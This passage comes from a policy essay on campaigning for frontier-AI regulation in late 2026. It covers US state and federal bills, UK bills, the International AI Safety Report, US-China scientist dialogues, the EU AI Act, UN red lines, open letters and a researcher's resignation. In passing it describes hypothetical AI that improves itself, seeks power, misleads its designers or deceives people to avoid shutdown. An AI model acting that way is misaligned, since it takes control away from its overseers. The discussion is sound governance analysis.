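SB 53 gave campaigners elsewhere a text that a governor had signed. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it included a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after legislators agreed to replace much of it with wording close to California's. The New York law kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

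Utah's HB 286 also used California's figures. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, put the heaviest duties on companies with revenue of at least $500 million, and gave them 15 days to report an incident. It added a child protection plan for popular chatbots. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, was a Republican in a Republican state, and a House committee approved it without dissent. The Republican White House then told the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate.

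Legislators can defend a copied text more easily because companies already comply with it elsewhere. Copying also carries over the original's gaps unless someone fixes them, and some states have added provisions. In 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, a frontier AI law that includes the independent audits California had dropped. In September 2026 California enacted the first state law with rules for how independent auditors evaluate AI products. According to The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, an OpenAI executive announced the company's support at about the time the governor's office said he had signed it. Support that late could hardly have affected the outcome, but it may make it harder for OpenAI to oppose similar laws in other states.

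### A bill or an amendment

British campaigners face a different problem, because the government controls most of Parliament's time. ControlAI helped write NC12, the amendment on emergency data centre shutdowns. It also drafted a complete bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in 2026.

Sobel's bill would ban the development of AI that could seriously damage national security by disabling or evading the authorities. It would also restrict earlier steps towards such systems, create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison, and require ministers to seek a worldwide ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills like this, introduced by an MP rather than the government, very rarely become law. They run out of time, and few have the government's support.

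Such a bill can still be useful, because it gets its sponsor a speech in the House of Commons and makes campaigners turn a slogan into definitions that other people can criticise. Sobel's bill defines the banned systems by what they could do. This avoids an arbitrary limit on computing power, but a regulator would have to judge the abilities of a system that does not exist yet. Occasionally the government adopts the idea behind a failed bill. In 2005, MPs from three parties presented a bill drafted by Friends of the Earth, which did not pass but was followed by the government's Climate Change Act in 2008.

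An amendment is shorter than a full bill and joins one that Parliament is already debating. Ministers can usually defeat it with their majority, but first one of them may have to explain, on the record, why the government doesn't want the proposed power. But an amendment has to fit the subject of the bill. A bill on the security of digital infrastructure could include a clause about shutting down data centres, but not a worldwide ban on superintelligence. A group with one precise request should normally look for a suitable bill to amend, and write its own only if none is coming.

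### State laws and federal preemption

American campaigners also have to defend their state laws against preemption, in which a national law overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, House Republicans failed to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill, according to Semafor's *State-level AI regulations*. President Trump then signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to cancel state laws.

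The industry's argument for a single national law is reasonable in principle. A company sells the same model in every state, and 50 definitions of the same product would waste money. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a debate that smaller businesses would suffer most and that some might withdraw from difficult states. His association estimates that preempting state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the tax figure depends on the association's own assumptions.

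This argument applies better to state AI laws in general than to those on frontier models. The association counted 131 AI laws that states enacted in 2025, on many different subjects. The frontier laws in California and New York mostly cover a few very rich companies and resemble each other closely. A small firm that builds an app on someone else's model has few obligations under either.

The hardest fight of 2026 began on 4 June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined duties for frontier companies with a three-year freeze on state laws on how developers build AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

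Later that month Demand Progress, a campaign group, and more than 130 other organisations wrote to congressional leaders asking them to reject the draft. The signatories ranged from SEIU, a large trade union, to the Center for Biological Diversity. They argued that only states were enforcing protections against AI, and that the few regulatory laws states had passed were "intentionally harmonized, not conflicting", according to Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*. Separately, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use the freeze to get state laws struck down in court.

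On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the leaders of the Senate. Encode, the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies all signed, as did five individuals, including Daniel Kokotajlo. They made three demands:

- The government, and not the companies, should set binding safety standards.
- Independent evaluation of advanced models should be compulsory.
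- Federal law should be a floor, which means that states could still pass stricter rules.

The June coalition was more than six times as large. Its members only had to agree to oppose the freeze, so a union worried about jobs and a group worried about deepfakes of women could both join without agreeing on what Congress should do instead. The September signatories had to agree on what a law should contain, so their letter gave senators' staff more to work with, though phrases such as "binding standards" still left most of the law to be drafted.

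### How the House bill changed

Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into 11 bills and introduced the one on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. A frontier model is again one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out duties that grow with the size of the company. All frontier developers would publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents, including any loss of control, even one that injures no one. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in recent spending on AI development would also publish a safety plan and undergo yearly audits. The largest would have to give a licensed verification organisation continuing access to their records. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

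The bill also revives the argument about vagueness. The verification organisation would judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. It is hard to see how an auditor would weigh faster medical research against a small chance of mass death. The standard also gives companies no clearer guidance than SB 1047's "reasonable care".

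The July version of the FRONTIER Act narrowed the June draft's preemption of state law to transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The preemption still covered the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which Rep. Lori Trahan's summary names as targets, but it left in place state laws on children, privacy and consumer protection. That was enough for Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft while offering to help fix it. The group now backed the bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* from Trahan's office.

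Encode was more guarded. In *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Calvin called the new version "meaningfully better" but said important issues remained. A researcher at the Institute for Law & AI called it by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours compulsory audits, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Trahan's office chose these quotations, so they are weak evidence of how widely people liked the bill. They do show which changes critics had asked for. They also show that groups that criticised the draft in detail and kept talking to its authors got some of what they wanted within seven weeks.

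After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Trahan went further. Her new summary, released on the 19th, turned the preemption clause into a floor, as the September signatories had asked the Senate to do. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, had likewise urged Congress to build on the strongest state protections. A floor would raise its own disputes over whether a state law that is stricter on audits but looser on reporting counts as more protective. It would also give industry much less of what it wanted from a national law.

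### Where the federal bills stand in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act has not reached the House floor. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined package ready for a House vote in December. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), he had not agreed to Trahan's changes by 1 December, and she was considering going ahead without him. The full text of the new version was still unpublished at the end of November. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress begins in January, it will expire and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

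The Senate's main effort is at an earlier stage. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, has been negotiating with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In September, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described a version of the proposal that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send in government auditors. The negotiators were also discussing a role for federal courts in blocking unsafe models, and limits on states' power to enforce their own laws about some of the same risks.

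Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In November he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. On 4 December, AP reported that lawmakers had no clear consensus on what a final law should contain or whether it should override state laws (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

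Democrats will control both chambers from January, but they can't pass a law alone. They will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to advance. Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI companies. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so even with every Democrat in favour, it would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. Until something changes, the binding American rules on frontier models will be state laws, and campaigners who want stricter rules have a better chance in state legislatures than in Congress.

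## Working across borders

Campaigners who can't get a law through the US Congress could look for help abroad, as the relatives of people abducted by Argentina's junta did in the 1970s. Chinese citizens who worry about AI have even less room to campaign at home. Most of the world's people live in countries without a frontier AI company, so foreign firms and governments make the decisions about frontier AI that affect them.

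### Testing the boomerang pattern

The boomerang pattern needs a group blocked at home, foreign allies whose government has leverage, and a home government that eventually gives way.

American safety groups are only partly blocked from influencing policy at home. Congress has passed no law on frontier models, but several states have, and senators of both parties invite safety researchers to testify. A group that can use these channels gains little by asking a foreign government to pressure the US government, and it might lose Republican allies.

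In China, a law in force since 2017 puts foreign NGOs under police supervision, and an activist who asked Washington to press Beijing would be taking a serious personal risk. The Chinese who speak publicly about catastrophic AI risk are mostly senior scientists, who can already reach officials and so don't need to go through Washington.

Small countries have the least say. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, co-hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown with the United Nations in November 2026. She said that an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that her government needs an off switch for AI it has bought, according to the Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. The boomerang model doesn't cover this case, where the government itself can't get a hearing.

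Leverage is even harder to find. The junta wanted American military aid and export finance, but no country supplies the United States or China with anything so easy to withhold. The Netherlands and Taiwan come closest, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. But both places rely on the United States for their security, and most of the pressure has come from the United States, which persuaded the Dutch to restrict sales to China.

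Large markets offer another kind of leverage. President Emmanuel Macron of France told the Bridgetown summit that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security. By his count, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). The European Union is a big enough market for such a condition to hurt companies, but the condition would not apply to the American government, which has threatened tariffs over European rules for its technology firms.

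No campaign on frontier AI has used pressure from abroad to change a government's policy. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked governments at the Bridgetown summit for a common framework on AI risks within a year, but the Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The British MP Liam Byrne pressed for METR's full report on Anthropic, but his request went to a company rather than a government, and the company refused.

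Other ways of working across borders have got further.

| Route | What it needs | Main example in AI | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Boomerang** | A blocked group and a foreign government with leverage | Appeals to Washington and Beijing through the UN | No commitments |
| **Agreement among scientists** | Experts whom several governments trust | The International AI Safety Report and the dialogues with Chinese scientists | Shared descriptions of the risks |
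| **Lobbying in a large foreign market** | Legislators willing to regulate imports | The Future of Life Institute in Brussels | Binding duties on companies |
| **Copying a campaign** | Staff and receptive legislators in each country | ControlAI in Britain, Canada and Germany | Signatures and hearings |

### How the International AI Safety Report is made

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 summit in Bletchley Park, Britain. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide its staff, but Yoshua Bengio and a writing team of more than 30 people control the text.

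According to the second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), governments and international organisations nominate an expert advisory panel. Specialists comment on early drafts, and then a combined draft goes to the panel, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reviewed the 2026 edition, as did the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Institute for Law & AI. The panel gives only technical feedback. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility.

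At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, representatives of 195 governments approve summaries line by line, and a full cycle takes five to seven years, according to Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*. Governments find it hard to disown a text they have approved this way. But a report on frontier AI that took five years would describe models that were no longer in use.

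A nominee who disagrees with the AI report can't block it. When the interim version appeared in 2024, the Irish representative published a short dissent, complaining that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any supporting government. Bengio also brought critics into the process. Sayash Kapoor, who regards AI as a normal technology, was one of the writers, and his co-author Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, as were Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

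More than 30 countries and organisations nominated panel members for the 2026 edition, including China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, the EU and the UN. The United States nominated someone for the 2025 edition but is not on the 2026 list. Nominating an expert doesn't commit a government to anything, so the American absence matters mostly as a signal, and it is an unhelpful one because the US has the most frontier companies. Many American researchers still worked on the report.

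Campaigners who fear extinction say the report is too timid. When Bengio announced an update in October 2025, Connor Leahy praised the effort behind it but complained of the "complete absence (even downplay)" of superintelligence, existential risk and loss of control. The exchange appears in Segerie (2026), *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of the French group CeSIA. Leahy's complaint fits the next full edition less well, since its section on loss of control runs to about eight pages, slightly longer than those on cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. That length doesn't settle whether the tone is right.

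AI ethics critics have a better case than they did a year ago. The 2025 International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues dropped them in 2026 to concentrate on frontier risks, partly because a new UN panel was going to cover broader concerns. That division of work makes sense only if officials read the UN panel's report as well as the safety report.

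### Dialogues with Chinese scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring senior Chinese and Western scientists together in private, much as the Pugwash conferences did for physicists during the Cold War. Bengio and Russell convened the meetings with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao is the only Turing Award winner based in China.

At Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, the participants agreed that uncontrolled development of frontier AI could pose unacceptable risks to humanity. They wanted governments to require registration of the largest models, and AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. In Beijing the following March, they agreed on five red lines. No AI system should:

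- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines.

Later meetings moved on to enforcement. In Venice in September 2024 the scientists called for international arrangements to prepare for AI emergencies, and in Shanghai in 2025 they asked for red lines that governments could verify.

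The agreement is valuable because the scientists come from rival countries and none of them gains a national advantage by exaggerating the danger. But it reflects a narrower range of opinion than it appears to, because the organisers invited people who already took the danger seriously. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Yao and Zhang are senior advisers to it, so an official who reads both that report and the dialogues' statements isn't getting two fully independent assessments.

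Some evidence suggests an influence on policy, but none of it is conclusive. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, cites the Ditchley and Beijing statements in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. Six months after the Beijing meeting, a Chinese standards body published a safety framework that listed AI becoming uncontrollable as a future risk, and a second version in 2025 covered it at greater length. But in 2021, official Chinese ethics guidelines had already required AI to remain under human control, so the idea was not new to the government.

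The scientists' list had even less influence on the best-known agreement between the two governments. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which was not one of the five red lines. According to a Berliner Zeitung headline two years later, the two countries were setting up an AI hotline. The scientists had proposed something similar in Venice, but governments have used hotlines since the Cuban missile crisis and could easily have thought of one themselves.

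Unlike the American arms controllers of the 1960s, who held posts in the White House and the Pentagon, most of the Western scientists in these dialogues have no government position. They can show a president that Chinese experts share a concern, but can't put it on the agenda of a negotiation.

### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended use. It set strict requirements for systems that screen job applicants, for example. A model that could write poems, screen applicants and produce computer code had no single intended use, so the draft's rules largely did not apply to it.

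The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit with staff in Brussels, pointed out this gap to the Commission that August. It argued that the law should cover general-purpose systems directly. Otherwise, it said, the duties would fall on smaller firms that build products on these systems but can't inspect how the systems work.

The member states' first response came in November 2021, when Slovenia, which was chairing their negotiations, proposed a text that named general-purpose systems but exempted most of them. France took over the chair and reversed this in 2022. That December, the member states adopted a version with duties for general-purpose systems. ChatGPT had been released only days earlier, so most of the drafting came before the public had heard of it.

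The duties nearly disappeared a year later, when France, Germany and Italy proposed self-regulation for the underlying models. The final law requires developers of all general-purpose models to document them, with some exceptions for open models. If a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, its developer must normally also test it, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

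The best evidence that the institute had some influence is that it was raising the problem in 2021, when few others were. But academics and other campaign groups soon made similar arguments, and after ChatGPT's release legislators could not ignore general-purpose AI.

The AI Act comes closer than any UN appeal to giving foreigners power over American AI companies. It applies to any company that sells a model in the EU, with or without Congress's approval. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that explains how to comply, while Meta refused. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. Segerie fears that it will rarely use this power, as he says has happened with the EU's law on social media, so campaigners still have work to do in Brussels after the law passes.

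### Copying a campaign

ControlAI developed a method of briefing politicians in Westminster and then used it in other countries, including Canada, where its work helped bring about parliamentary hearings. Repeating a campaign in this way doesn't require leverage over a foreign government, because local staff can make requests of their own legislators. Politicians who hesitate to go first can also point to colleagues abroad who have already signed.

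The legislators who are easiest to persuade may be in countries with little control over frontier AI. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons faced a similar problem. It united hundreds of organisations behind a single request, helped secure a UN treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, and won the Nobel Peace Prize that year, but no country that has nuclear weapons has joined the treaty. A ban on superintelligence signed by Canada, Germany and Britain but not the United States and China would have the same weakness, although it might make it more embarrassing for those two countries to refuse.

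Few groups have the staff to work across borders. Segerie estimates that AI safety governance has about 45 non-technical organisations and 500 people worldwide, whereas the UN's climate process has admitted 3,907 NGOs as observers. He concedes the comparison is loose, because the climate figure includes industry groups.

### Red lines at the United Nations

CeSIA, The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to agree on enforceable limits on AI by the end of 2026. The Future Society followed the call with a closed session of 76 experts from 16 countries, which it describes in *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026).

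Meanwhile, the UN was setting up two bodies of its own. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, who serve in a personal capacity (EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026)). The panel said in its preliminary report that AI might do catastrophic damage, on its own or through misuse, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*.

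Pouget and colleagues had advised the UN to write its reports jointly with governments, as the climate panel does, and to leave independent science to a separate body. They thought a scientist-led UN panel might waste the UN's main strength, which is that governments feel bound by what they have helped to write. The choice of co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, adds to this problem. Ressa announced the Global Call at the General Assembly and Bengio signed it, so a government that dislikes the panel's findings can say the co-chairs had already taken sides.

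The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities there, according to IISD. But red lines were not among the four areas of emerging agreement in the co-chairs' September summary. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists those areas as the promise of AI for development, the gap between rich and poor countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation.

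The breadth of the Dialogue explains much of this. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) argues that including everyone makes the process legitimate but makes agreement on substance harder. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible". The United States and China both attended, but *The Internet Had a North Star* (Komaitis, 2026) found them reluctant to make collective commitments.

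With less than a month of 2026 left, governments have not reached the agreement that the Global Call asked for. The idea still has support inside the UN, whose human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for common safety limits and independent verification in September (Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026)). Norway and Finland have also issued a call to control frontier models, and 32 states and the European Commission had signed it by November, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The next Dialogue is in New York in May 2027.

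### What the 1,534 submissions asked for

Before the Geneva meeting, the UN invited written submissions from anyone. CeSIA downloaded 1,534 of them and searched for exact words. Segerie used the results to argue in an essay that almost nobody raises existential risk, even in a consultation on AI governance. A reader then had one of Anthropic's Claude models check every submission for loss of control and got a much higher figure, so Segerie had another Claude model check again.

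| What was counted | Method | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cyber" | Exact word search | 518 | 34% |
| "Superintelligence" | Exact word search | 15 | 1% |
| "Takeover" | Exact word search | 1 | 0.1% |
| Concern about loss of control or similar | AI model checked all 1,534 | 108 | 7% |
| Concern framed as existential | AI model reread 64 that CeSIA had tagged | About 9 | 0.6% |
| Calls for red lines | CeSIA's count | Over 200 | At least 13% |

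Searching for "takeover" was a poor test because it missed submissions that used other words to describe AI deceiving its operators or resisting correction. A search for "existential threat" would have wrongly counted *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, in which Bryson (2026) asked for "no nonsense" about AI being an existential threat. Segerie accepted that "takeover" was too narrow and added the 7 percent figure to the essay.

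The lower figure is uncertain too. The reread covered only the 64 submissions that CeSIA's own tool had tagged as discussing AI with its own goals. It therefore missed at least 44 of the 108 that the reader's check flagged, and some of those it missed may discuss extinction. Neither side gave an error rate for its model. The counts support only the claim that about one submission in 14 raised loss of control and far fewer spoke openly of extinction.

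Segerie attributes the silence largely to self-censorship and gives one good example. About ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed the Global Call, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. They named no specific risk in it because they feared that officials who disagreed with their choice would stop reading. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own text. Segerie now also regrets removing a detailed explanation of the risks from the Global Call's list of questions and answers.

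But submissions could have left extinction out for more ordinary reasons. The UN's form limited answers to 300 words, and its questions included what would make the Dialogue a success. More than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and many of the people who wrote them probably had more immediate concerns.

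Calls for red lines also differ in what they would prohibit. Global South Alliance (2026) wanted limits on uses that endanger human rights, democracy and social well-being. Global Partners Digital (2026) had in mind mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and manipulation. After the Dialogue, five civil society coalitions published a longer list in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). It included AI that helps people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which overlaps with the scientists' Beijing statement, but it left out AI that improves itself or escapes control. A campaigner would therefore mislead a minister by saying that over 200 submissions backed red lines against loss of control.

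### Is AGI an American preoccupation?

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, noticed after the 2026 AI summit in Delhi that talk of very powerful AI had become almost impolite in global policy circles. Many people there saw AGI (artificial general intelligence) as an American imperialist idea. On this view, Americans decide that the future belongs to machines only they and China can build, then ask everyone else to spend scarce diplomatic time controlling them. Countries without reliable electricity or computing power have more urgent needs.

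The consultation supports part of this objection. EIN Presswire reported that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The five coalitions wrote that poorer countries bear much of the burden of the mining, energy use and badly paid work behind AI, while the benefits go elsewhere. Even the Indian minister's foreword to the 2026 International AI Safety Report ties safety to fair access to computing power and data.

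One reply is that dangerous AI would not stay where companies build it, and poorer countries are less prepared for it. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, has pointed out that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A failure of an American model could therefore do more lasting damage in Barbados than in California. The argument is strong when the risk is cyberattacks, because everyone can see the gap. When the risk is loss of control, it is less persuasive to people who doubt that AI systems capable of escaping control are coming.

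People outside the United States also raise the subject. In the reader's check of the UN submissions, one of the passages on AI that deceives people to avoid being shut down came from a submission listed under the African Union.

A better approach is to offer countries both safety controls and access to AI, so they don't have to choose between them. Participants in Bridgetown backed an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips for countries that have none (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). So far, the access is mostly a promise. Guterres wants about $3 billion to start a fund for building AI capacity, but the summit's declaration named no donors. Safety groups that want votes from poorer countries could lobby rich governments for that money.

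For *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project in Geneva, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts, with Latin America as their main case. The experts took catastrophic risk seriously but ranked military uses of AI as the most severe danger. They trusted academics and civil society more than companies, but thought those two groups lacked the power to shape decisions. Ebner and colleagues conclude that cooperation is most feasible on capacity-building, incident reporting and a common vocabulary for risks, none of which requires a country to accept an American forecast about AGI.

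### The charge of foreign influence

In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the US attorney general to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British institute, had broken the law by failing to register as a foreign agent. Cruz was about to become chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. He presented the centre's work in Washington as part of a foreign effort to push the United States towards heavy regulation.

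It was reasonable to ask whether the centre had to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938. The Act covers people who try to influence American policy at the request of a "foreign principal", which can be a private organisation based abroad as well as a government. It has exemptions, including one for some people who register as ordinary lobbyists. The answer would depend on who did what in Washington and for whom.

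Cruz offered too little evidence for his broader suggestion. A group can give advice from abroad without a foreign government ordering it to, and the centre published its research under its own name. Much of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, an American organization. American groups and companies often lobby abroad too, as the Future of Life Institute and Meta did over the EU AI Act.

Still, legislators are entitled to know when advice comes from another country, because the people giving it won't live under the law or vote for the politicians who pass it. In February 2025 the new attorney general, Pam Bondi, limited criminal cases under the act to conduct resembling traditional espionage, which made a case against a research institute unlikely. But opponents can still hurt a bill politically by calling it foreign, even if no one is prosecuted. British groups that work in Washington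 can reduce the risk by getting legal advice before they lobby, naming their funders on every briefing, and letting American partners argue for American laws.

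## Using public warnings, open letters and elections

Officials can easily ignore a private warning, so campaigners who want to make inaction harder also take it to the public.

Press coverage works mainly by raising an issue's salience, or prominence in the minds of the public or officials. During the 1968 American presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most. The voters' ranking almost exactly matched the issues' ranking in the news they were getting. McCombs and Shaw called this effect agenda-setting. Coverage affects which issues people think about, and politicians expect questions on those issues. It may do little to change people's opinions on them. The match didn't prove that coverage shaped voters' priorities, since editors also follow their readers. But in later experiments, people who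 watched extra television coverage of a problem came to rate it as more important.

Open letters lend authority to claims about AI, because officials who can't judge a claim themselves can see which experts signed it. Elections put pressure on legislators, who may lose votes or face heavy hostile advertising if they ignore an issue or take the wrong side.

### Four open letters

Four statements have done much to carry fears about advanced AI to the public.

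| Statement | Signatories | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause letter** (Future of Life Institute, March 2023) | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and eventually more than 30,000 people | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, with a government moratorium if companies refused |
| **Extinction statement** (Center for AI Safety, May 2023) | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | No specific action, only that the risk of extinction be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war |
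| **Superintelligence statement** (Future of Life Institute, October 2025) | Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and more than 100,000 others | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| **Pacing the Frontier** (July 2026) | More than 1,100 employees of frontier companies | Government support for ways to slow AI development if necessary |

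The pause letter specified what companies should stop doing, above what threshold and for how long, so anyone could see that no company complied. Musk registered his own AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter. The organisers had not checked the early signatures, and journalists found false ones, including one in Xi Jinping's name. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors, whose research the letter cited, objected that it focused on imaginary future minds instead of the harm companies were already doing to people.

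The 2023 extinction statement was one 22-word sentence. It made no demand, which is probably why the heads of the leading AI companies could sign it and keep building AI. This made it a weak commitment, but it has been very useful for politicians and campaigners to cite. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament that September, and ControlAI still opens its briefings with it.

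In 2025 the Future of Life Institute again asked for a specific policy, a ban on developing superintelligence, and this time no head of a leading AI company signed. But the signatories included Steve Bannon, who had been Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who had advised Obama and Biden, so legislators of either party could find a familiar name on the list. The ban would be lifted only with broad scientific agreement and strong public support. Those conditions are harder to defend, because the statement doesn't say how to measure either one.

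Pacing the Frontier attracted company leaders with a milder request. It asked for a way to slow down but left open whether anyone should use it. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They wrote that society might need the option of buying time to deal with new risks, and that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone.

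These signatories had seen unreleased models, so their signatures are better evidence about the technology than a prince's. But an Anthropic employee risked little by signing once the chief executive had signed too. The argument about competition may well be true, but it also gives a company a reason to keep developing AI while it waits for governments to act. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes another letter that officials had to consider that summer, on the importance of open-weight models, which are harder for a government to slow down.

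### Jacob Coxon's resignation

One employee's resignation soon drew far more attention than the letter that 1,100 people had signed. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He had won two medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, studied at Cambridge and joined OpenAI in 2023, according to a Wall Street Journal profile that Hindustan Times reprinted as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. At both companies he worked on pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data, rather than on safety research.

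Coxon wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI sincerely believed that it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In the Journal's first story, which To Vima republished, he said that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He thought no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down together.

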